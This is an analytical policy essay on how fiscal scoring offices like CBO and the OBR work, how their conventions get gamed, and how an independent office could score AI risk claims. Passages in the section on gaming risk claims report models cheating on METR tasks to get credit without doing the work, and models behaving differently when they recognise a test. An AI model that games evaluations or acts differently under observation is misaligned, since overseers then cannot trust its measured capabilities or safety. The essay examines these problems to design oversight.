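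The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for an assessment before it announces measures that cost at least 1% of GDP in any year, apart from temporary responses to an emergency. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce the assessment anyway. The Act wouldn't have let the OBR stop the 2022 mini-budget. The threshold is also high, at roughly £30 billion, so a chancellor could spend all of today's headroom without reaching it.

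### Comply or explain

European Union countries rely partly on a milder rule called "comply or explain". A government must follow certain assessments by its national fiscal council or publicly explain why it hasn't. A 2024 reform of the EU's budget rules gives governments two months to do so.

In October 2018 Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office refused to endorse the government's forecast of 1.5% growth for 2019. The economy minister, Giovanni Tria, defended the forecast in parliament and kept it. The European Commission then objected to the draft budget, partly because the forecast lacked an endorsement, while investors were demanding higher interest on Italian debt. In December the government lowered its forecast to 1%, which was still too high. The refusal gave the Commission an independent judgement to cite, though it didn't change the forecast by itself.

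### Where the authority comes from

Fiscal scores get their authority from legal triggers, official status, reputation and markets, and most offices depend on more than one of these. A legal trigger such as the Byrd rule works if lawmakers are willing to apply the penalty. Official status makes the OBR's forecast hard to avoid, though Kwarteng did so by not requesting one. CBO relies more on its reputation. Comply-or-explain rules also depend on reputation, because a minister's explanation is embarrassing only if people trust the fiscal council more than the minister.

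Markets react fastest. On 30 October 2024 the yield on ten-year gilts had fallen by 0.10 percentage points before the OBR published its forecast. Just over two hours after publication it was up 0.03 points on the day, according to Bruce and Ravikumar in *UK's Reeves scrapes home against new fiscal rules, gilts wobble*. The OBR's current estimate of how interest rates affect government debt costs implies that a lasting rise of that size, 0.13 points, would add about £2 billion a year.

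But investors don't always respond to headroom. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) reports that they had expected the fall to £15 billion in October 2026, and that gilts barely moved as Healey spoke. Investment Week's *U.K. Budget*, a sponsored commentary, argues that investors care more about borrowing over the next year than about a target for 2029–30. Its author has products to sell, but the argument fits the reaction that day.

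### What an AI risk score could be attached to

Governments already attach consequences to official estimates in several ways that an AI office could copy. The last column applies each one to the misuse example, in which the developer estimated the extra risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and the office estimated it at 1 in 500.

| Use of the score | Precedent | In the misuse example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication beside the developer's claim | Congressional committees print CBO's estimates in their reports on bills | Readers see both figures together |
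| Duty to explain a gap | Comply or explain in the EU | The developer explains why it expects 2% of attempts to get past its safeguards, when the office expects 10% |
| Conditions on release | The Federal Reserve estimates large banks' losses in a recession and uses the results to set how much capital they must hold | An agency requires stronger safeguards first |
| Audit | The US tax authority scores tax returns to help choose which to audit | Auditors start with the safeguards |
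| Compulsory insurance | US nuclear operators must carry cover for accidents | The premium reflects the office's score |
| Liability | Courts can consider whether a company ignored a known danger | Victims cite the score in a lawsuit |

Publication is the easiest consequence to introduce, and the office could do it without the developer's agreement. Its effect would depend entirely on the office's reputation, which would be weak at first.

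Requiring developers to explain large gaps between their figures and the office's would put pressure on them without giving the office a veto. The law would need to define how large a gap requires an explanation. One option is to compare the developer's figure with the office's published range. In the example the range runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 150, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 would require an explanation and a claim of 1 in 1,000 would not. The law would also have to require developers to give a number, or they could avoid the duty by describing the risk only as "very low". The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate, has a similar arrangement. The Department of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects one.

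Conditions on release would have more force but could reproduce the problems of headroom. Suppose the law barred any model that scored above 1 in 1,000 a year. With 20 attempts a year and a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of success, release would depend on whether the office estimated that more than 5% of attempts got past the safeguards. The developer would have a strong reason to dispute a difference the office could hardly measure. It would be better for a high score to trigger a step that people are willing to take, such as another month of testing, than a ban that a government would keep waiving, as Congress waived the Medicare cuts.

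In the United States, an executive agency would have to impose any such condition, so the law would also have to say whose score the agency uses. Otherwise, the agency could choose the developer's. The law could make the office's score the default and let the agency's head depart from it through a signed, public decision, much as senators must vote openly to waive the Byrd rule.

The 1993 precedent would help with risks that the office can't quantify. For a loss-of-control claim, a rule could apply if the office concluded that a release would materially increase the risk, even if it couldn't estimate by how much. The office would have to make such findings sparingly, since almost any new model might increase some risk.

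A score that only decides which companies to audit first needs less precision, because it can be wrong about one company and still be useful. A mistake would take up some of an honest developer's time, but it wouldn't keep a product off the market.

If victims could use the score in court, developers would have lawyers examine every document before the office saw it, and their staff would have another reason not to write down doubts. Congress dealt with this problem for the National Transportation Safety Board by barring its accident reports from lawsuits for damages. For AI, it could instead let courts see the published score but not the confidential material behind it. That might keep some of liability's deterrent effect, although developers would still worry about what the office would publish.

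The office should also be able to start a score without a request. A rule like the one in the 2024 Act could require developers to notify the office before a major release. If a developer didn't, the rule could require the office to tell the legislature and start a score.

### Whether insurers or investors could react like bondholders

Britain pays more to borrow when investors lose confidence in its budget. AI developers face nothing similar when people lose confidence in a risk claim. Insurers are the obvious candidates to play the investors' role, because they would lose money if they accepted a claim that was too optimistic.

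Their influence would depend on how much cover developers had to buy. With $1 billion of cover, the expected payout in the misuse example is $2 million a year using the office's score and $100,000 using the developer's. The $1.9 million difference is about twenty minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so it would hardly affect a decision about safeguards. With $100 billion of cover, the difference would be $190 million, enough for a finance director to notice.

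Insurers might not offer that much. American nuclear operators must together provide about $16 billion of cover for a single accident, and nuclear insurers have decades of operating records to work from. In late 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Most commercial policies also renew once a year, which is too slow for a model that may lose its lead within weeks. Insurers could still help by requiring tests before covering a developer, but they wouldn't react within hours.

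Shareholders in a listed developer could act on a score, but they care about the company's losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If an attack would make the shares of a $1 trillion developer worthless, a 1 in 500 annual risk of such an attack would cost shareholders an average of $2 billion a year, or 0.2% of the company's value. Share prices often move by more than that in a day. Even if investors expected the same risk for ten years, the loss would be about 2%. Some might even buy more shares, reasoning that a model dangerous enough to get a bad score must be very capable.

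Investors would care more about a score that could delay a release. If a new model would raise the developer's $50 billion of annual revenue by a fifth, a three-month delay would cost it $2.5 billion in sales, and investors would feel that loss far sooner than losses from a catastrophe that might never happen. They would probably react to a bad score within minutes, mostly because of what the law allowed an agency to do with it.

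## How scoring conventions are gamed

Once a score can remove a provision from a bill or delay a product, the people it affects have a reason to seek a better score. They can learn the scoring conventions and design a policy that does well under them, without lying or pressuring the analysts. An honest office that follows its own rules will then publish a misleading number.

### Changing the baseline

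Suppose a tax cut that costs the government $100 billion a year is about to expire, and a bill would renew it for ten years.

| Baseline | What happens without the bill | Score over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | The tax cut ends on schedule | Costs $1,000 billion |
| Current policy | The tax cut continues | Costs nothing |

The government borrows the same amount whichever baseline is used to score a tax cut. Either baseline is reasonable on its own, and if Congress always used the same one, the cost would appear in a score at some point. Switching between them can leave most of the cost out of the scores. Suppose Congress first passes a tax cut for two years and scores it at $200 billion under current law, which assumes the cut will expire on schedule. If it then renews the cut for ten years under current policy, which assumes the cut will continue, the renewal scores as zero.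 Over twelve years the government gives up $1,200 billion, but the scores add up to $200 billion.

The US Congress did something close to this in 2025. Most of the individual tax cuts in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 were due to expire at the end of that year, which had kept down the act's official cost. According to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*, renewing them would add $4 trillion to deficits by 2034 measured against current law, and nothing measured against current policy. CBO had used current law for 40 years, according to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025). In the new budget plan, the House's tax instructions also used current law and allowed up to $4.5 trillion in extra deficits, while the Senate's instructions put the cost of renewing the 2017 cuts at zero.

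Senator Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, chose the baseline numbers for spending and revenue. He said section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act gave him the authority to set them, according to the committee's *Chairman Graham*. A Democrat challenged a ruling that the Senate had to rely on the committee's figures but lost by 53 votes to 47, The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* reports.

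Graham also had to decide what "current policy" meant. The Joint Committee on Taxation had told senators there was no agreed version, so members who wanted one had to set its terms, according to CRFB's *Senators Push Back Against Current Policy Gimmick*. The version the Senate used counted 26 provisions of the 2017 act as already extended.

CBO prepared estimates on both baselines. The June figures below come from CBO (2025) and CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). The figures for the final law come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

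| | Graham's baseline | CBO's own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill's tax and health title, to 2034 | Cuts deficits by $295 billion | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion |
| After 2034 | The bill doesn't increase deficits | The title increases deficits |
| Final law, to 2034 | Cuts deficits by $366 billion | Adds $3.4 trillion |

The same analysts gave opposite answers on whether the tax cut would increase deficits after 2034, and each answer was correct for the baseline it used. Graham's baseline mattered because without it, opponents could have used the Byrd rule to remove a permanent tax cut that had no offsetting savings.

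Brady makes a reasonable argument for a current-policy baseline. Congress routinely renews expiring provisions, so a projection in which they all lapse makes future deficits look too small. CBO's legal baseline already departs from current law, because CBO has to assume that most large spending programmes continue after they expire and that Social Security keeps paying full pensions after its trust fund runs out. Assumptions like these added $3.1 trillion to its projected deficits for 2026–2035, and food assistance alone accounted for $1.1 trillion of spending. A senator could fairly ask why the baseline extends an expiring food programme but not an expiring tax cut.

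But that argument supports choosing one baseline and keeping it. A consistent current-policy scorer would have counted the 2017 cuts as permanent in 2017, at a much higher cost. Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 2025 method to a tenant's claim that renewing a lease for another year costs nothing because it's an extension. Democrats have also used the current-policy comparison. In January 2013 Congress made most of President George W. Bush's tax cuts permanent but let them lapse for the highest earners. CBO scored this as adding nearly $4 trillion to deficits over ten years, while President Obama's White House presented it as raising more than $600 billion.

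A president can also move the baseline by issuing a regulation. CBO's baseline includes the full effect of a final rule and typically half the effect of a proposed one. In November 2020 the Trump administration issued a rule on drug rebates in Medicare that CBO expected to increase federal spending. The rule never took effect. Congress delayed it repeatedly and each time counted the avoided spending as a saving, including about $120 billion in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

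### Expiry dates

Putting an expiry date on a tax cut lowers its score without changing what taxpayers get at first. In 2001 the budget plan allowed tax cuts of $1.35 trillion over eleven years, and the law Congress passed had an official cost of $1.349 trillion. Friedman, Kogan and Greenstein (2001) showed in *New Tax-Cut Law Ultimately Costs as Much as Bush Plan* that the law fitted because every cut expired at the end of 2010, a year before the period ended, and many phased in slowly. The estate tax would be fully repealed for only one year. They estimated that the cuts would cost $4.1 trillion in the following decade if they continued.

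Two years later the limit was $350 billion. Under the new law, lower taxes on dividends and capital gains were set to end after 2008, and some benefits for families after 2004. Gale and Orszag (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, calculated that the law would cost $1.09 trillion by 2013 if Congress extended its temporary provisions. The House Speaker, Dennis Hastert, said openly that it "could end up being a trillion-dollar bill, because this stuff is extendable".

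Some expiry dates are sensible, because a temporary investment incentive can persuade firms to invest sooner and an end date forces legislators to reconsider a policy. Gale and Orszag accepted both arguments in principle but thought neither explained the 2001 and 2003 tax laws. The supporters' later behaviour fits that view. By January 2004, President Bush was calling for the cuts to be made permanent, according to Brookings' *Key Points on Making the Bush Tax Cuts Permanent*, and Congress extended them in 2010. CRFB's *Bush Tax Cuts Turn Ten* (2011) estimated that the 2001 cuts and their later expansions would cost well over $2 trillion by 2012.

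Even if a scoring office suspects all this, it has to publish the lower figure, because it scores a bill as written. The 2025 law contains ten temporary tax provisions of its own. Making them permanent would add $858 billion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, which would raise the law's total cost, including interest, from $4.1 trillion to $5 trillion. If a future Budget Committee chair repeats Graham's choice, renewing those provisions will score as zero, and most of their cost will never appear in an official score.

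### Moving costs and savings through time

Legislators can put savings inside CBO's ten-year window and costs outside it. They can also spend money in the first year and promise to recover it in the last. In Brady's example, a 2021 law that spared Medicare from automatic cuts raised spending by $7.1 billion in 2022 and offset this mainly with cuts in 2030 and 2031. The totals balance because scores leave out interest on the money borrowed in between. At 3% a year, the interest on $7.1 billion over eight or nine years would be about $2 billion.

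Congress has also raised money by letting companies put less into their workers' pension funds. Contributions are tax-deductible, so companies pay more tax at first and less later, when they make up the shortfall. If they do so after year ten, the measure appears to raise money.

### Drafting to a target: the 2010 health law

President Obama told Congress in September 2009 that his health plan would cost around $900 billion over ten years and that he wouldn't sign one that added to the deficit. This gave drafters two targets. In March 2010, CBO estimated that expanding insurance coverage would cost $938 billion and that the whole package would reduce deficits by $143 billion.

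Much of the deficit reduction that CBO projected for the Affordable Care Act came from real tax increases and cuts in what Medicare paid providers, but some of it depended on scoring conventions. The main insurance subsidies started in 2014, so the ten-year score included only about six years of them. A new long-term care insurance scheme would collect premiums for five years before paying anyone, which accounted for about $70 billion of the savings. The administration abandoned the scheme in 2011 because it couldn't find a way to make it pay for itself, and Congress later repealed it. Drafters also left out a costly correction to Medicare's fees for doctors, which Congress had been making every year or so. CBO told Representative Paul Ryan that including it would turn the saving into a $59 billion cost.

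The score influenced the policy. Some senators wanted insurers to spend at least 90% of premiums on medical care or refund the difference. CBO warned that a rule this strict would in effect make private insurance a government programme, and that CBO would count the premiums in the federal budget. The final law set the minimum at 80% or 85%, depending on the market.

CBO also expected the law to reduce deficits in its second decade, so the late start wasn't hiding a long-run loss, and it would be unfair to call the whole exercise a trick. A target score can push drafters to find real savings or revenue, but also to look for items that score well and will never happen. A scoring office can't easily discourage the search for empty items without also discouraging the search for real ones.

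### Restraint that never arrives

A British chancellor can increase headroom against the fiscal rules by promising tighter tax and spending plans in later years, because the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is not allowed to consider alternatives to the government's stated policy.

Fuel duty is the standard example. Since 2011, forecasts have included annual increases in line with inflation, and chancellors have cancelled them every year. In March 2022 the government also cut the duty by 5p a litre, to 52.95p, for twelve months, but the cut was still in force four years later. Fuel duty raises about £24 billion a year, so each penny raises roughly £0.45 billion. If a chancellor says that the 5p cut will end and that the duty will then rise by 3% a year for three years, the forecast rate would reach about 63p. If people bought the same amount of fuel, the forecast would include nearly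 £5 billion a year of extra revenue, about half of the £9.9 billion of headroom that Reeves had in autumn 2024.

Spending plans leave more room for gaming, because departments often have no budgets for the later years of a forecast. In March 2024 the government planned for day-to-day spending to grow by only 1% a year after inflation from 2025. It protected health, defence and some other areas, so the remaining departments faced real cuts of more than 2% a year, but it hadn't said which services would lose money. Hughes, who then chaired the OBR, told a House of Lords committee that calling the plans a work of fiction was generous, since the government hadn't even written them down. After the election that summer, the new government increased planned spending by about £70 billion a year.

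The current fiscal rules somewhat reduce the scope for this kind of gaming. According to the Treasury Committee, the target will settle on the third year of the forecast, and the government has promised to set departmental budgets every two years, each time covering at least the next three years. Promises about year five will then do less to help meet the target. But the 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29, one year short of the present target year. The committee also notes that successive chancellors have changed the rules.

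### Which defences worked

CBO's main defence against gaming is to publish a second estimate. When a bill renews a programme that the baseline already assumes will continue, CBO typically gives the cost both with and without that assumption. It did the same for the tax cuts in 2025. The second estimate informed the public well, and even the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, put the $3.4 trillion figure in its headline. But it had no effect under the Senate's rules, because the presiding senator had already ruled that only the Budget Committee's figures counted.

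Estimates of alternative policies help counter gaming through expiry dates, but somebody usually has to request them. According to Zaretsky's *New Tax Law, New Consequences*, CBO produced the $5 trillion figure for the 2025 law because Senator Jeff Merkley asked what would happen if its temporary provisions became permanent. CBO answered after the president had signed the law. Gale and Orszag wanted CBO to put such projections prominently in every major budget analysis, which would at least remove the need for a request.

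Long-run estimates have had more force because the Byrd rule penalizes deficits after the ten-year budget window. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiration of the 2001 Through 2006 Tax Cuts* explains that Congress gave the 2001 tax cuts an expiry date to avoid breaking this rule. A rule against hiding later costs therefore encouraged legislators to write temporary laws that they intended to renew.

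Fixed guidelines protected scores best. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act sets its own baseline and requires OMB to ignore costs and revenues that a bill only shifts into or out of the ten-year window. In its 2026 scoring under the act, OMB counted the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts, even though the administration objected to the baseline (White House 2026). Graham's choice of baseline couldn't change the one Congress had written into law for OMB to use.

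Gale and Orszag considered pay-as-you-go rules the most useful single remedy for artificial expiry dates. But they assumed Congress would let the rules apply, and Congress instead set the running totals to zero (White House 2025).

The process for changing a scoring guideline matters as much as the guideline's content. CBO, OMB and the two Budget Committees share a set of scorekeeping guidelines, and all four must agree to change one. But in 2025, a committee chair who wanted that year's reconciliation bill to pass could choose the baseline for scoring it without the others' agreement.

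### How a developer could game a risk claim

AI developers can game scoring conventions more easily than legislators can, because they write most of their own. Each of the budget devices has a close counterpart in AI risk assessment, and a developer could use several of these without intending to mislead anyone.

A developer can game its scores through its choice of scenarios, either by picking threats that it handles well or by dividing one danger into many. If a company rates ten threats at 1 in 10,000 a year each, every one may look negligible, but the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its safety framework tracks, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies and other rules. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but it means the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that a model could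 cross.

**Defining the harm narrowly.** In the earlier misuse example, the office estimated the extra risk of an attack at 1 in 500 a year. Suppose that figure covers any attack that kills more than 50 people, and one such attack in a hundred would kill a million. A developer that counts only the attacks that kill a million can report 1 in 50,000 for the same model. An annual figure can also be too narrow for a decision whose effects last longer than a year. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and a risk of 1 in 500 a year comes to about 1 in 50 over ten years.

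A developer can get a reassuring result by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. If a model completes a dangerous step in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a reassuring result can partly reflect the test rather than the model's usual behaviour.

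### How METR counted cheating

A single scoring convention can greatly change a result, even when the evaluator isn't trying to favor anyone. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model sometimes cheated during the tests, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Depending on how METR counted those attempts, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

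Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30.

| How cheating counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| As a success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

On tasks of this length, the model's success rate is below 50% under one convention and above 50% under the others. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate difference in the rate can produce a very large difference in the estimated time horizon. The highest of METR's figures is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress.

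METR didn't regard the figures as robust, and the two higher ones are well above the 16 hours up to which it trusts its tasks. The right convention depends on the purpose. A customer who wants a week's work done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone estimating what the model could do honestly might exclude the attempts where it cheated, although it may have cheated because those tasks were too hard for it. For a loss-of-control claim, the cheating is evidence, and a scorer who records it only as a failed task would make a less trustworthy model look less dangerous. A developer free to choose its convention could cite 11.3 hours when discussing a safety threshold and 270 hours when selling the model.

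### Rewriting a threshold as it gets near

In May 2025, Anthropic amended its "ASL-3" security standard about a week before releasing its first model under the stricter ASL-3 protections. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the company's systems who might steal a model.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its thresholds and safeguards. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

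Anthropic said openly that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also said that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. These are serious arguments, and the one about competitors is probably the strongest, because a company that paused alone could lose a great deal and make the world little safer. But all of them were available when Anthropic first made the promise, and it found them persuasive as the promise became harder to keep. A policy that a company can revise whenever it becomes constraining gives outsiders little assurance, even if each revision is reasonable.

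### Using rivals as the baseline

Comparing a new model with competitors' models is the nearest equivalent of a current-policy baseline, and it leaves out more of the total added risk with each release. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time without AI, and developers release ten models in turn, each raising the success rate by 0.02 percentage points over the previous one. The rate is then 0.3%, three times the original, though no developer has reported an increase of more than 0.02 points.

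OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The promise to announce the change is valuable because readers can then see that the baseline has moved.

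### Defences an AI office could borrow

Someone other than the developer should write the list of scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose. Developers could add scenarios but not remove any, and the office would publish the total risk as well as the separate figures. The office might also keep some test details secret. The Federal Reserve long withheld parts of its bank stress test models, partly to prevent banks from tailoring their loans to the models.

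If the office published scores both with and without rivals' models in the baseline, it should count only the rival models on sale at a fixed date. It would move that date on a set schedule, never at a developer's request, and recalculate recent scores each time. The fixed date would stop the baseline from rising with each release, as it does in the example of the ten models. A developer whose product really adds no risk could still point to the comparison with current models.

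Changes to thresholds need a similar rule. International accounting standards usually require a company that changes an accounting policy to recalculate earlier years' results, so that investors can compare them with the new ones. An AI office could score each model against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any change. Developers could still correct a badly written threshold, but readers would see whether a model had passed only because of the correction. The office could also apply the old threshold to any model already in training, which would remove most of the benefit of a last-minute revision.

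The office should set a minimum standard of effort to guard against weak testing. It could specify the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of expert work, and report how results changed as testers put in more effort. If a model was still improving when they stopped, the office should label the result a lower bound. The office should also have a convention for cheating. It could count cheating in the way that fits the claim, and also publish the results of counting it other ways.

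Long-run estimates are the hardest part of fiscal scoring to apply to AI risk. CBO can project a tax cut twenty years ahead with some confidence about what the tax is, but nobody knows what defences or rival models will exist in five years. An AI scoring office could reserve long-run estimates for decisions that a developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

CBO's experience suggests that a second estimate will inform readers even when those in power prefer the first. For the second estimate to affect a decision, though, no one who gains from a good score can choose the conventions. Developers, like anyone else, should be able to comment on a proposed convention, but a change should need the office's agreement.

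## Accuracy records and published models

Few readers can redo a score, but they can check a scoring office by comparing its past estimates with what happened and by examining the data and models behind its current ones.

### How far off the forecasts are

An office's forecasts can be inaccurate without being biased. If it overestimates revenue by 6% one year and underestimates it by 6% the next, its average error is zero, but its average absolute error, which ignores direction, is 6%. The first figure measures bias and the second measures accuracy. CBO (2023) uses both to judge its economic forecasts, along with two measures of how widely the errors spread.

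People who argue about CBO sometimes confuse its average error with its average absolute error, which ignores whether projections were too high or too low. According to CBO (2026), its revenue projections for the coming year have had an average absolute error of about 6% since 1983, compared with about 3% for spending. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cites the 6% while arguing that CBO has repeatedly underestimated revenue, but an absolute error can't show that. An earlier review, summarised in CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, found an average error of 1.2%, meaning that CBO had tended to overestimate revenue slightly. For projections of the sixth year, the average error was 5.6%. The complaint fits some recent years better, since CBO underestimated revenue by 10% in 2022, 1% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, though it overestimated revenue in 2023.

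The results for fiscal year 2025 show how much depends on what counts as an error:

| | CBO's June 2024 projection | CBO's January 2025 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $334 billion too low | $203 billion too low |
| Spending | $121 billion too low | $102 billion too low |
| Deficit | $214 billion too high | $101 billion too high |
| Deficit, leaving out customs duties | $95 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

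CBO's January projection assumed that the tariffs in force on 17 January 2025 would stay in place. The new administration raised them, and customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the $76 billion CBO had projected. CBO normally counts such a difference as an error, and did so here, but it also published the results without customs duties. The $13 billion in the last row understates CBO's errors, because it had underestimated revenue from other sources by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two mistakes nearly cancelled out.

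CBO (2024) reviewed its spring projections from 1984 to 2023 and found that it had usually overestimated deficits and, further ahead, debt. Its near-term errors were about the same size as the administration's. A separate review of its economic forecasts, going back as far as 1976, attributes forecast errors to recessions and recoveries, oil prices, changes in productivity and the long fall in interest rates. The fall in interest rates probably explains some of the overestimates, since it made the government's debt cheaper than CBO had expected. Even *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a critical essay, says CBO's short-run economic forecasts generally compare well with those of other forecasters.

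The OBR's recent errors went the other way. According to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25, while the OBR had forecast £87 billion in March 2024, only a year ahead. Nearly all of the gap came from spending, which was £64 billion higher than forecast. About £26 billion of that came from decisions the government made after the forecast, and £18 billion from inflation and interest rates. Another £19 billion came from the OBR's own methods and judgements. For example, it expected departments to underspend their capital budgets by more than they did.

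The OBR's forecast of tax receipts looked almost perfect, but that was partly luck. Higher wages and prices raised receipts by £20 billion more than the OBR had expected, and its models had overestimated what a given economy would yield by about the same amount. Checking only the total would have missed both errors.

Outside forecasters did no better on borrowing, though two years ahead they were much closer on growth and inflation:

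| Forecast | Outcome | OBR | Median outside forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing in 2024–25, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Borrowing in 2024–25, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Growth in 2024, two years ahead (%) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflation in 2024, two years ahead (%) | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The borrowing comparison is a little unfair to the OBR, because outside forecasters could assume the government would abandon its 2024 spending plans.

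These reviews are useful mainly because they lead to specific changes. In March 2022 the OBR assumed that higher energy prices would add 25% to their direct effect on inflation as firms and workers reacted. It later concluded that the figure was closer to 50%, and changed its assumption and its equations for wages and inflation. It has also found that it consistently underestimates insurance premium tax, and is looking for a better way to forecast it.

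### Why a single law is harder to grade

CBO's accuracy records don't show whether its score of a particular law was right. Its average absolute error in forecasting the next year's deficit is 1.1% of GDP, or about $330 billion. CBO estimates that the 2025 tax and spending law will cost about $340 billion a year, so the score could be badly wrong without the error standing out in the deficit. CBO also adds its estimate of each new law to the baseline before comparing the baseline with the outcome, so any error in the score is mixed in with errors about wages, interest rates and everything else.

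The 2010 health law is one of the easier cases to check, because parts of it have separate entries in the government's accounts and enrolment can be counted. Glied, Arora and Solís-Román (2015), in *The CBO's Crystal Ball*, compared CBO's projections for 2014 with what happened. CBO had overestimated enrolment in the new insurance marketplaces by 30% and their cost by 28%, and underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14%. Its projections were still closer to the actual results than those of many other prominent forecasters. The error in marketplace enrolment would have been 18% if CBO had correctly predicted incomes and health care prices.

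Those figures can be used to check the enrollment forecast, but not the claim that the whole law would reduce deficits by $143 billion. Testing that claim requires knowing what Medicare would have paid hospitals without the law. The law that took effect also differed from the one CBO had scored, because the Supreme Court later made the Medicaid expansion optional and Congress repealed some of the taxes.

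The score of the 2017 tax act is harder to grade. RealClearMarkets points out that CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts by 25% in 2022, and supporters of the act often treat strong receipts as proof that the corporate tax cut cost less than its score. But inflation that year was the highest in four decades, and a company whose prices and costs both rise by 10% reports 10% more profit and pays 10% more tax without having grown. The pandemic and the government's spending in response also affected profits. To grade the score, an economist would have to estimate what companies would have paid in the same economy under the old 35% rate, and that estimate would be about as disputable as the original.

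Open the Books, a group that campaigns against government waste, argues that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate but that it has been "wildly incorrect" on major laws, according to The Washington Stand. That could be true, because major laws change behaviour the most and so should be the hardest to score. But critics choose which laws to discuss, and nobody has graded a representative sample of CBO's estimates, so it's hard to know whether the famous misses are typical.

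### Whether independence reduces optimism

Van Geest's case for fiscal councils rests on the claim that governments are too optimistic. Frankel (2011) had already tested that claim in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, using official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, the forecast budget balance was better than the outcome by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms, when governments tended to assume that good times would last. It was also larger in countries subject to the euro area's deficit limits, presumably because a government can appear to meet a limit by forecasting more growth.

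Chile was an exception. The government gets its estimates of long-run growth and the long-run copper price from panels of independent experts, and its forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms. This is encouraging, but Chile is only one country, and a government willing to let outsiders estimate those two numbers may already have been unusually careful.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect across countries, using the IMF's data on which of them had a council. Countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and their governments complied more often with their fiscal rules. *Independent Fiscal Councils* describes this evidence as tentative. As with borrowing costs, careful governments may be more likely to set up councils.

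European law partly gets around this problem. Since 2013, euro-area governments have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed, so some governments that were reluctant to have a council set one up too. But growth picked up soon afterwards, which would have made most forecasts look less optimistic with or without a council. Comparing countries with and without councils in the same years would deal with that, but few EU countries still lack one.

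The two longest public records, CBO's and the OBR's, don't show whether independence makes forecasts more accurate either. CBO's near-term errors are similar to the administration's, which might mean that independence adds little, or that the President's forecasters are more careful because Congress can compare their forecasts with CBO's. The OBR is fully independent of the Treasury but still spent years expecting a recovery in productivity that never came. In November 2025 it cut its assumption for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. An independent forecaster has less reason than a minister to be optimistic, but it can still be too optimistic for years.

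American forecasts made in 2025 will provide another test. According to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, CBO expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and about 1.8% a year after that, close to what the Federal Reserve and most outside forecasters expected. The President's budget office expected about 3% a year. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* found the administration's figures well above both CBO's and the median of a survey of professional forecasters in the later years. Five years of growth at 3% rather than 1.8% would make the economy about 6% larger, so by 2030 it should be fairly clear which forecast was closer.

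### Data and code

Before outcomes are known, readers can examine how an office reached its numbers. CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports that the office released 51 data files in 2025, including the projections behind its baseline and details of individual programmes such as food assistance. CBO also offers spreadsheets that people can use without writing code, including one that lets them change four economic variables and see the effect on the budget.

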